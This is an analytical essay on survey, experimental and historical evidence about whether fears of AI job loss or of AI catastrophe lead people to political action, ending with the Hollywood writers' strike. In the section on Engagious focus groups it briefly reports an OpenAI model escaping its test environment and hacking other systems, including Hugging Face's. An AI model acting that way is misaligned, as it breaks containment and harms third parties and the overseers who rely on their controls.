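The clearest evidence of a gap between what voters believe about AI and how much priority they give it is a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine *The Argument* ran from 29 May to 3 June 2026. Jain (2026) reports in *NEW POLL* that 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two. The other numbers in the table are calculated by subtraction, and all are percentages of all voters.

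| | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks extinction from AI likely | 2 | 25 | 27 |
| Does not, or is unsure | 4 | 69 | 73 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

About 7 percent of those who thought extinction likely (2 out of 27) treated AI as a top issue, compared with about 5 percent of everyone else. Rounding in the published figures could widen that small difference or reverse it. Expecting extinction apparently made voters little or no more likely to prioritize AI. About two-thirds of the voters who prioritized AI did not expect extinction, and presumably had other reasons.

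The poll's full title says that these voters "don't care", which goes too far. A voter who ranks AI third, behind rent and her mother's medical bills, is among the 93 percent. Others may have been thinking of the distant future when they said extinction was likely, or may not have thought much about it before the poll.

Jain does not report the same breakdown for job loss, but only 6 percent of voters put AI in their top two, which limits how many of those who feared job loss could have done so. Suppose 71 percent of voters expected fewer jobs, the same share as adults in Pew's June survey. Even if that group included every voter who prioritized AI, they would be only 6 out of every 71 people in it, so at least 91 percent of the group would have left AI out of their top two. Using the Reuters figure of 53 percent, who worried about their own household, the minimum is about 89 percent. So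 most people who hold either fear do not vote on AI, and job loss has no clear lead in these polls.

Polls may miss some of the fear of losing jobs to AI. A voter with this fear can name the economy as her top issue, and a pollster will not record that as concern about AI. A voter who fears extinction has no similarly respectable issue to name instead. But politicians who hear that voters care about the economy may respond with tax cuts or cheaper petrol, and the fear of AI behind some of those answers would then not affect AI policy.

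The economy was the top issue for voters before the November 2026 midterm elections. In a Pew survey that included 3,917 registered voters (Kiley, Shepard et al., 2026, *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*), 84 percent called the economy very important to their vote (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). The economy, health care and the war with Iran led Gallup's October ranking of issues (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

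AP-NORC included AI in its own list when it surveyed 1,119 adults from 8 to 12 October. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) gives the shares who named each issue among the most important to their vote:

| Issue | Share |
|---|---|
| Economy | 85% |
| Cost of living | 84% |
| Health care | 69% |
| Iran war | 64% |
| AI | 35% |

That 35 percent is nearly six times the figure in *The Argument*'s poll, but AP-NORC's respondents could name several issues, and most did. *The Argument*'s limit of two forced people to leave issues out, as a voter with one ballot must. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters said on election day that the economy was the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten said the state of democracy. The remaining three in ten were split among all other issues, including AI.

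### How the wording changes the numbers

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026), Max Roser, founder of Our World in Data, compared five American surveys to see how much their conclusions depended on the question. In all five, more people had a negative view of AI than a positive one. The size of the gap varied widely, mainly because some pollsters offered a middle answer and others didn't.

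In Pew's poll, 52 percent of people were more concerned than excited about AI, 9 percent were more excited, and 37 percent were equally concerned and excited. The ratio of concerned to excited was nearly six to one. Gallup also offered a middle answer, that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. 52 percent chose it, while 39 percent said AI did more harm and 9 percent said it did more good. When Quinnipiac asked a similar question in March without a middle answer, 55 percent chose harm and 34 percent chose good, a ratio of less than two to one. That is 16 points more for harm than in Gallup's poll and 25 points more for good. Many people who choose the middle answer may therefore lean towards AI when they have to pick a side, though the questions were not identical, so the comparison is loose.

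The share of people with extreme views is probably more useful for predicting action than the totals, since people with mild opinions seldom protest. In an Ipsos survey of 2,545 adults in October, 17 percent called AI extremely bad for society and 2 percent called it extremely good. That 17 percent is much smaller than the 71 percent who expect fewer jobs, but it is still millions of people.

Wording matters even more for extinction. In a September poll by Quinnipiac, 73 percent said they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Roser takes this to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That is a fair reading, but a person can be somewhat concerned about something she thinks has a one in a hundred chance of happening. When *The Argument* asked whether extinction was likely, 27 percent said it was. A campaigner trying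 to show that the public feared loss of control would quote Quinnipiac, while a sceptic would quote the 6 percent who put AI in their top two.

Small choices in poll design can produce results that seem contradictory. Gallup's respondents were more likely to expect job losses within ten years than Pew's were within twenty, even though the twenty-year period includes the first ten. One reason may be that Pew let people say they were not sure, which 14 percent did.

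Roser left out polls that use opt-in panels, whose members sign themselves up. In one such poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked the same question of people it had recruited at random, 3 percent agreed. Opt-in polls tend to exaggerate rare and shocking opinions because some members click through the questions without reading them. Anthropic's survey used YouGov's opt-in panel, so it would not have qualified despite its very large sample. Its margin of error of 0.6 points covers only random sampling error, and interviewing more people from the same panel would not correct for differences between people who join it and people who don't.

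### From answers to action

Answering a poll about AI takes little effort, and respondents may not have thought about the subject all week. Issue rankings are a better guide to action because people have to compare AI with other things they care about, but the rankings describe priorities on the day of the interview, which a triggering event could change.

Jain gives the example of abortion. Polls before 2022 showed that Americans did not want the Supreme Court to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, but not how badly overturning it would hurt Republicans. AI could follow the same course, and there is some sign of this in *The Argument*'s poll. In most industries, voters opposed a ban on automation. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. This fits the idea that people want action once they can see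 the harm. However, an abortion ruling takes effect at once and it is obvious who is responsible, which makes it more like an AI accident than like gradual job losses.

Answers about what people would want after a crisis deserve less trust. In the same poll, voters said they would support a jobs guarantee or a universal basic income if AI caused the problems they feared. Jerusalem Demsas, who edits *The Argument*, objected that nobody had told the voters whether the income would be $15,000 or $50,000 a year.

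Pollsters could collect better evidence. Pew and Gallup keep standing panels, so they could question the same people before and after a wave of layoffs or an AI accident and see whose priorities changed. They could also ask people how worried they think their neighbours are. If most people guessed too low, that would support the idea that many are hiding their worry, as Kuran's theory would suggest.

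Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own. He pictured self-driving trucks on the interstate day and night. He also mentioned *The Terminator*, in which machines try to wipe out humanity. A pollster would count him as worried about both dangers. But he said that there was nothing he could do to control AI, and that it was going to evolve. Koopmans and Duyvendak thought that a similar sense of powerlessness had led the French to accept nuclear power. If many worried Americans feel as Theusch does, more worry will not be enough to make them act.

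## What experiments and message tests show

Polls record what people already think. Experiments can give different messages about AI to randomly chosen groups and test whether the groups answer or act differently. Very few experiments have compared job loss with loss of control in this way, and most of those measured only what people said they believed or would do.

### Ranking jobs against extinction

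*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison. The researchers wrote 18 short messages about the risks of AI, three each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (chiefly human extinction). In October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans online. Each person answered 15 questions, and for each question chose the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages.

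The test used maximum difference scaling, in which people choose the most and least compelling messages. This keeps them from rating everything as important, as most people did when AP-NORC asked about protecting workers and keeping AI under control. A message scored around zero if people chose it as most compelling about as often as least compelling, and higher the more often they preferred it. Messages about jobs had the highest average score, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

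Trippenbach and colleagues treat the scores as a measure of potential to mobilize. They wanted to find messages that would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative, but nobody in the test did either, so the scores measure attitudes to messages. The scores are also relative, because even someone who would never do anything about AI had to pick a favourite from each set of four. The ranking would be the same whether all six themes could bring people out to protest or none could.

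An average can also hide a small group that responds strongly. Suppose one message persuades one reader in twenty to join a campaign but seems absurd to the other nineteen, while a second message seems sensible to everyone but moves nobody to act. The second would easily score higher on this test. In Granovetter's model, though, a movement needs a few people who will start alone. Trippenbach and colleagues mention in a footnote that warnings of mortal danger moved people in the AI safety community, themselves included, to act. They regard such people as atypical, which is probably right, but the first members of a movement are usually atypical too.

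The researchers suggest three reasons why messages about existential risk scored low: people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to dangers they can't connect with their own lives. The test could not separate the effects of these three. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind but scored somewhat higher, so avoiding thoughts of death is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

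The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they advocate the approach their test supports, which is to rally people around everyday harms to win laws against AI risks in general. That is no reason to doubt the counts, but they also wrote the messages, and with only three per theme, one bad message can sharply lower a theme's average. The mental health theme scored well below zero, but it would have scored zero without one message about an AI therapist who made the speaker doubt what was real.

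Participants in their focus groups cared a great deal about jobs, the winning theme, but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Sterri and Skjelbred expected this self-blame if jobs disappeared slowly. A message about jobs can therefore be compelling without giving people a reason to protest.

### A script with a real incident in it

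The focus groups in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggest a way to use both fears. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down to show how they are reacting as they listen. Engagious ran two rounds, in late July and in August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

In July, the script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the August round, the full story came out about an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the incident. Most participants had never heard of it,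 many were horrified, and talk of catastrophic risk no longer seemed like fearmongering to them.

Engagious recommends that speakers follow a fixed order, starting with present harms such as lost jobs, data centres and damage to children, then moving to the incident, then to possible catastrophes, and finishing with specific regulations. If that is right, existential risk may have scored low in the ranking test partly because people were given each message as a single sentence, with nothing before it to make the danger believable.

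The evidence for this is thin. Engagious gives neither the number of participants nor any scores, and describes the incident's persuasive effect only as "sizable". The August script also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and replaced a weak argument that AI makes people stupid with a stronger one that AI is dehumanizing. The incident was probably the biggest change, but nobody can tell how much of the difference it made.

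Engagious also found in July that participants supported all six regulations it tested whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so they did not have to be persuaded of the danger to agree. Persuading them might still affect how much they would do to get the regulations passed, but Engagious did not measure that in these groups.

### Promising to sign a petition

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey experiment that included a real petition. It surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Most read a statement by an imaginary politician, while a control group read nothing. A pessimistic version of the statement predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised to protect workers, an optimistic version predicted new jobs and promised to promote AI, and a balanced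 version combined the two.

The pessimistic statement raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, from 64 percent in the control group, and the share who gave job losses as a reason by 12.1 points. But it had no significant effect on whether people said they would sign any of three petitions, each matching one of the statements. In the control group, 45 percent were willing to sign. The optimistic statement lowered willingness by 3 points and the balanced one by 3.5, so the paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, fits the results for those two statements but not for the warning about jobs.

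At the end of the survey, people received a Change.org link to the petition they had chosen. About 43 percent of the whole sample had said they would sign, but only about 3 percent did, so measuring intentions alone would have overestimated action by a factor of fourteen. The polling company would not allow the link to appear straight after the question, and the delay surely reduced the number of signatures.

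The petition to protect workers from AI received 36 percent of the actual signatures, and the balanced petition received 52 percent. In the control group, 45 percent of people promised to sign a petition, and 17 percent chose the worker petition, which is 38 percent of the promises. The two groups are not quite the same, but people worried about jobs were apparently no more likely than average to sign as promised.

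Battiston and colleagues could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so nobody knows whether the warning about jobs led more of them to sign. Even if they had matched them, with roughly 3,000 people in each group and so few signatures, they could have reliably detected an effect only if the warning had raised signing from 3 percent to more than 4 percent.

The statement's effect on opinions also faded. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the same people about two months later, those who had read different statements no longer differed in the policies they wanted. The pessimistic politician also promised to deal with the problem, which makes the experiment a weaker test of whether fear of job loss triggers action. Some readers may have felt they could leave it to him, much as some students in Hong Kong stayed at home when they learned that plenty of others would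 march.

### Bad news about work

Other experimenters have tried to alarm people about their jobs, with little success. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes a March 2024 survey of 2,440 American adults by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. A control group got no date. Together, the three groups became modestly more worried about unemployment caused by technology, but they barely changed their estimates of when jobs would disappear and were no keener on retraining programmes, a basic income or limits on automation.

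Only the people who read the 2060 version were significantly more worried about losing their jobs than the control group. This is the opposite of what we would expect if closer dangers were more frightening. Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have seemed more believable. In early 2024, many people would have found it hard to imagine AI replacing nurses within two years. Campaigners who warn that AI could soon escape human control face the same problem, and the real incident in the Engagious script may have worked because it made the danger harder to disbelieve.

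Zhang had found something similar five years earlier in three experiments, reported in *No Rage Against the Machines*. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2019), making people more aware of workplace automation did not reduce their opposition to globalization or increase their support for policies to prepare workers for automation. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) adds that people still opposed trade and immigration after seeing evidence that automation was a much bigger threat to jobs. So workers who already blame foreigners may keep blaming them after learning about automation, but Hall's forecast of a backlash requires people to blame AI.

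Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, gave people news about how technology would affect either routine work or white-collar work, and compared them with a group that read something unrelated. They expected the news to increase support for regulating AI, especially among people whose kind of work it described. The average effect was modest, but among people who knew more about technology it was strong and in the predicted direction. These people may differ in other ways too, but if their knowledge explains the result, the same news could have more effect as the public learns more about AI. In Battiston's survey, only 24 percent of the control group knew that chatbots work by prediction.

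*The Impact of Fear of Automation* (Golin and Rauh, 2022) is the one clear exception to these weak results. Golin and Rauh surveyed 4,284 American workers in spring 2022 and asked each to estimate their chance of losing their job to automation within ten years. The average answer was 35 percent. Half of the workers then saw their own estimate next to the average estimate from an earlier survey of people in their occupation. For some of them, that average was higher than their own estimate.

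Workers who got bad news wanted more redistribution. When the number was 50 to 100 points above their own guess, their preferred income tax rate rose by 4 percentage points and the basic income they wanted more than doubled. They also said they were more likely to join a union, though not to retrain or change occupation. But they became less likely to say they would vote in the next presidential election. These are all opinions and intentions, and gaps of 50 points or more are extreme.

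The bad news probably had more effect here because it concerned the reader's own occupation, whereas Menon and Zhang described the fate of workers in general. The source of the number may also have mattered. Telling some workers that it came from people in jobs like theirs had a somewhat larger effect on support for redistribution than telling others that the same number came from Oxford economists. That fits the idea, from Kuran's theory, that people take a danger more seriously once they learn their peers are privately worried about it.

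A weak average effect can also hide strong effects in opposite directions. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave Americans and Germans scientific findings about how automation is likely to affect work. The findings made people less worried on the whole, but shifted their demand for policies in opposite directions depending on their earlier beliefs. A campaign could therefore mobilize some people and reassure others while the average hardly changed.

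The experiments give different results on what worried workers want. Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022), in *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, found that workers concerned about technology wanted governments to slow it down, but found little sign that they wanted more compensation. The workers in Golin and Rauh's study, however, wanted higher taxes and larger payments. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, surveyed about 6,000 Americans and Canadians in November 2023. The 37.5 percent who saw AI chiefly as a replacement for workers supported taxing AI, regulating it and cutting immigration more than optimists did. This is a correlation, and the survey's experiment, which told some people about AI's benefits for different types of workers, hardly changed anyone's beliefs.

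### Losing faith in politics

Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026) found an effect similar to the drop in voting intentions that Golin and Rauh found. In *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, they describe experiments on nationally representative samples of 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and 1,200 in the United States. Participants read either that AI would destroy more jobs than it created or that it would create more than it destroyed. Those who read that AI would destroy more jobs reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with future AI developments.

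ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy* calls the experimental effect "very large" but gives no number for it. It also says the average answer in a related European survey was well above the midpoint of a five-point scale, but the average was 3.16 and the midpoint is 3. The article may therefore overstate the experimental effect too.

A bigger uncertainty is that Granulo and colleagues compared bad news with good news, without a group that read neither. The gap could mean that the prospect of job losses makes people less willing to take part in politics, or that the prospect of new jobs makes them more willing. Their survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries fits the first explanation better, since people who thought AI destroyed jobs were less satisfied with democracy and less engaged with technology policy. But that is also a correlation, and discontented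 people may be quicker to believe bad news about AI.

In Battiston's study, by contrast, people who read the warning about jobs were as willing to sign a petition as people who had read nothing, while the optimistic and balanced statements both made people less willing. The two results may be compatible because Granulo and colleagues asked about political engagement with AI in general, while Battiston's petition had a single demand, and the politician in Battiston's study had already said that governments could protect workers. People who expect to lose their jobs might give up on politics as a whole but still sign something they think could help. Granulo suggests in LMU's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026) that campaigners could tell people that AI's future depends on democratic choices. None of these experiments tested whether that would restore people's willingness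 to act.

Less trust in democracy doesn't necessarily mean less protest. People who have given up on parliament can still strike, and workers in Golin and Rauh's study became less interested in voting but more interested in unions.

### Warnings of catastrophe

Some critics of the AI safety movement say that talk of extinction distracts the public from AI's current harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total, most American and the rest British. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about either existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. A control group saw none.

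The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing such a disaster. On a five-point scale, the average rating rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, roughly equivalent to one person in four moving up a point. When the question used a ten-point scale, the rating rose by 0.31, which was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

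Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after correction, but the third and larger experiment found no such drop. Throughout, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms, including job losses, than existential ones. A campaign about loss of control therefore probably wouldn't make people less worried about their jobs, at least in the few minutes after reading a headline. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants about a petition for responsible AI, but their article reports only the results for beliefs.

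A longer and more personal argument seems to change people's views more. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how 89 people answered the same survey at the beginning and end of the event.

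After the talk, respondents' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 percent, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73 to 85 percent. People who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

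These people had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title, and they arrived with an estimate ten times the 5 percent chance given by the median AI researcher in a 2023 survey. Only about half of the audience of 180 completed both surveys. The study had no comparison group, one of the two researchers was the speaker, and listeners may have felt some pressure to agree with him. The survey shows that an hour of argument can change the beliefs of interested newcomers, but Kestin and Soares did not ask whether anyone planned to act.

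### Why the findings conflict

Part of the disagreement comes from what each team measured and when.

| Study | Survey or sessions | People | Closest measure to action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golin and Rauh | March to April 2022 | 4,284 | Intention to join a union or vote |
| Hoes and Gilardi | February to June 2024 | 10,800 | Beliefs about risks |
| Menon and Zhang | March 2024 | 2,440 | Support for policies |
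| Battiston and colleagues | October to November 2024 | 11,418 | Signatures on a petition |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | October 2025 | 1,063 | Choice of most compelling message |
| Granulo and colleagues | Published January 2026 | 2,402 | Willingness to engage politically |
| Kestin and Soares | March 2026 | 89 | Support for making the risk a priority |
| Engagious | July to August 2026 | Not given | Reactions to a script |

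The messages about jobs were compelling in the ranking test, but a compelling message can still change few opinions if people have heard it before. In Battiston's control group, 66 percent already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, so one more paragraph on the subject could not add much. Most people have thought less about extinction, so a few headlines could change their minds more easily. The small effects of warnings about jobs are therefore weak evidence that job loss itself would have a small effect, and Hoes and Gilardi's results do not show that catastrophe is the better trigger.

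Reading about unemployment is also different from being unemployed. A participant closes the survey and goes back to the same job, while someone who has been laid off faces the loss every day, and so do her family and former colleagues. That could make her angrier than any message would, or more resigned, as it did the unemployed in Marienthal. The same is true of accidents. Engagious could show people what one AI system had done to strangers, but not what it is like when a system shuts down their local hospital.

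Most of the surveys also took place before the events of 2026. Golin and Rauh questioned workers before ChatGPT existed. Gallup's polls show that American workers have since become more afraid for their own jobs. The date that Menon and Zhang's readers may have found hard to believe has arrived. A warning that people dismissed in 2024 might alarm them today, or it might have even less effect if everyone has already heard it.

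Each participant in these online experiments reads a message alone, but people decide whether to protest partly by watching one another. Newer surveys would have the same problem. A message that moves one person in a hundred would look like a failure in a survey, but it could start a strike in a workplace where that person's colleagues were nearly ready to act. To test this, researchers would have to give whole workplaces or groups of friends the same message, about jobs in some and about loss of control in others, and count how many people had donated, joined an organization or called a legislator a few months later.

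## Past resistance to machines that replaced workers

Workers have resisted machines several times in the past two centuries. Unlike participants in the online experiments, they acted in groups and had their own livelihoods at stake. But historical cases can't be rerun, and most involved a slump or a bad harvest as well as a machine, which makes the machine's effect hard to isolate. A study of English farm labourers in the 1830s partly addresses this problem by comparing thousands of places with and without the machine.

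### The Luddites, 1811 to 1816

The Luddite attacks began with a dispute about pay. Framework knitters around Nottingham made stockings on hand-operated frames for merchants called hosiers, and early in 1811 an agreement on wages broke down. According to History Today's *Yorkshire's Luddites*, small groups of knitters got into workshops that February and removed the jack wires from the frames, often hiding them in local churches. The hosiers conceded nothing, and after a mass meeting in Nottingham in March, the knitters began smashing frames. They continued into late autumn despite a heavy presence of troops. A reward poster in The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest* describes masked men with pistols, hammers and clubs entering the house of a knitter near Nottingham.

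In 1812 the attacks spread, mainly to Yorkshire and Lancashire. The Luddites took their name from an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd. According to The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*, many were skilled workers who had spent years learning their trade. They objected to employers who used new machines to replace skilled workers and push down wages. They also petitioned, protested in public and wrote to officials. Food was expensive too, and one letter signed "E. Lud" demanded higher wages and threatened to shoot farmers on their way home from market if they did not sell grain at a reasonable price.

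The Luddites had no legal union, because Parliament outlawed workers' associations from 1799 to 1824 (Marxists Internet Archive, *The Luddites and the Combination Acts*). But men in the same trade knew one another well enough to call a mass meeting and sustain months of attacks under surveillance. They swore oaths of secrecy, and a proclamation of December 1811 threatened informers with death. Spies provoked some of the militancy. A speaker in Parliament, quoted by The Victorian Web, said that ten people at one meeting near Manchester were magistrates' spies who had urged the others on.

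The government sent about 13,000 troops against the Luddites, according to EBSCO, a publisher of reference works. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813. The main wave of attacks had ended by December 1812, partly because of the repression and partly because the economy had improved, though isolated attacks continued until 1816. The Luddites did not get rid of the machines or win a lasting agreement on wages.

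### Captain Swing, 1830 to 1832

Farm labourers started the next revolt, which was larger. Threshing, or separating grain from its husks, used to keep them busy with hand flails through the winter and supplied up to half of their income in those months. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, so farmers needed far fewer workers.

The first Captain Swing riots broke out in Kent in August 1830, and about 3,000 followed across 45 counties over the next two years. The labourers' main target was threshing machines, and they attacked 514 in the second half of 1830 alone. They also burned farmhouses, drove out the officials who ran poor relief, and sent threatening letters signed in the name of the mythical Captain Swing, according to Conversable Economist's *The Captain Swing Riots* (2019). The army eventually put down the revolt, and a special commission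 passed 252 death sentences.

Besides the machines, possible causes included a poor harvest, news of revolutions in France and Belgium, and landowners' enclosure of common land where labourers used to graze animals. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tried to isolate the effect of the machines.

To locate threshing machines, the researchers searched for the words "threshing machine" in 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers published between 1800 and July 1830. They found 549 advertisements, some for farms that came with a machine and others from manufacturers listing their customers. They added machines mentioned in agricultural surveys of the time, and took their data on riots from a collection of court records and newspaper reports. The resulting data covered 9,674 parishes. Riots occurred in 13.6 percent of the parishes with no recorded machine and in 26.1 percent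 of those with one.

That comparison could understate or overstate how much the machines contributed to the riots. Farmers might have avoided buying machines where labourers seemed likely to riot, which would hide some of the effect. Or something else, such as the type of local farming, might have led to both machines and riots.

Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type as what economists call an instrument, something that affects how many machines a parish has but has no other connection with rioting. Early machines could thresh only wheat at a profit, and wheat was hard to grow on Britain's heavy clay. Labourers' anger could not affect a parish's soil, so if parishes with lighter soil had both more machines and more riots, the machines were probably the reason.

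Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil, and less than half as much rioting. Soil type had no clear relationship with unrest before 1830, with population density, or with spending on poor relief, which makes other explanations less likely but doesn't rule them out. For example, if wheat-growing parishes suffered more from the poor harvest of 1830, a check on earlier decades would not reveal it.

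By this method, each extra machine led to between 6.4 and 6.6 more riots, whereas the simple correlation had given fewer than 0.4. Much of the difference probably comes from machines missing from the record. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those had advertised one. Each machine on record therefore stands for several others, and a single real machine had a much smaller effect. The estimate also has a wide margin of error, from about 3 riots to nearly 10. Multiplying 6.4 by the 600 or so machines on record gives more than 3,800 riots, well above the number that took place. The study is stronger evidence that machines caused riots than it is for the number of riots they caused.

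Caprettini and Voth split the parishes into two halves by distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing centres. The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the nearer half, presumably because a labourer who lost his winter work could leave for a factory town. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, since labourers there had less to fall back on. Both results are tentative because the soil method was too weak to use on half the parishes at a time, so Caprettini and Voth relied on plain correlations.

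Voth told the American Economic Association that governments that want to avoid unrest must support people who lose out to new technology. Sterri and Skjelbred argue against income support from much the same premise.

The timing of the riots doesn't fit well with the idea that workers react to sudden losses. Farmers had been buying threshing machines at a faster rate since about 1810, so by the time anyone rioted, many labourers had lived with the machines for years. The bad harvest and the foreign revolutions may have turned an old grievance into action. Rioting then spread from place to place and was more common in parishes close to Elham, the village where it began. This pattern fits Granovetter's threshold model.

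### The automation scare of the 1950s and 1960s

When the Korean War ended in 1953, about 3 percent of American workers were unemployed. By the end of 1960 the rate was 5.6 percent, and many people blamed automation. Computers had begun to direct assembly lines and take over clerical work. *Confronting Automation*, by the historian Andrew Meade McGee, describes an "automation panic" among the press and the public. Employment in coal mining had already fallen by 46 percent between 1947 and 1954, which devastated parts of Appalachia.

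In August 1964 Congress responded by creating a National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. Its 14 members included union leaders, executives and the economist Robert Solow. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought its job was to "exorcise the specter of technological unemployment".

The commission's report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), concluded that technology had largely determined which workers lost their jobs, but not how many people were out of work. According to the report, unemployment had stayed high because spending on goods and services grew too slowly for a workforce that was expanding and producing more per hour. The commission recommended public jobs for people who could not find other work and a minimum income for families. It did not propose slowing technology down, and its chairman, Howard Bowen, rejected that idea in his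 introduction to the report. Three union leaders on the commission endorsed the report but complained that it lacked urgency.

By then the panic was fading. Unemployment fell from 5.0 percent when the president signed the law creating the commission to 3.8 percent when it reported, according to Conversable Economist (2014). A tax cut had increased spending, and the war in Vietnam was expected to reduce unemployment further. Bowen noted that people had started to worry about inflation instead.

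Low unemployment probably helps explain why no mass movement formed. A displaced worker could usually find another job, as labourers near factory towns could in 1830, and it was hard to persuade anyone that machines were abolishing work while employers were hiring. But the United States in the 1960s is a single case without a comparison, and other causes were competing for people's attention.

The episode is a partial test of Hall's forecast that a two-point rise in unemployment, blamed on AI, would start a backlash. Unemployment rose by more than two points between 1953 and 1960, many people blamed automation, and the result was a commission. The comparison is imperfect because the rise took seven years and economists had a rival explanation that the tax cut seemed to confirm. If AI took jobs faster than extra spending could create them, a government could not end the scare with a tax cut.

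### Selling the right to mechanize

Where unions were strong, they bargained over machines. The best-known deal covered American West Coast docks, where work rules had required employers to use larger crews than they needed. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) let employers abandon those rules and use labour-saving devices. In return, they agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund, on top of $1.5 million already collected. The fund paid for early retirement and guaranteed a minimum income to dockworkers who lost hours to the new methods, but not to those who lost hours in a recession.

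The agreement also made resistance expensive. If the union stopped work in violation of the agreement, employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day from the fund, about one day's share of the annual $5 million. The guarantee covered only men who were already fully registered, and employers could let the workforce shrink as those men left.

Peace lasted until shipping containers sharply reduced the work. In July 1971 about 15,000 dockworkers began a strike that closed the West Coast ports for a total of 134 days, with a court-ordered break in the middle. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969–July 1975* (1974), fully registered workers won a guarantee of 36 hours' pay a week, and employers agreed to a tax on certain containers that other workers packed or unpacked. A federal judge struck down the tax within months, and the ports kept using containers.

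### Hollywood and the East Coast ports

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the American screenwriters' union, went on strike on 2 May 2023 and reached a tentative deal on 24 September, according to Akin Gump's *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA*. AI was one major issue among several. The union had proposed barring studios from using AI to write or rewrite scripts. Vice's *The Hollywood Writers Strike Is Over and Yes, Studios Can Use AI* reports that the studios refused and offered annual meetings about technology instead.

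The final contract was a compromise. Under the terms in WGAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, a studio may give a writer an AI-generated script to work on, but it has to tell her that AI generated it and pay her the first writer's rate rather than the lower rate for a rewrite. She may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio can't require her to. The contract left open whether studios could train AI on writers' work.

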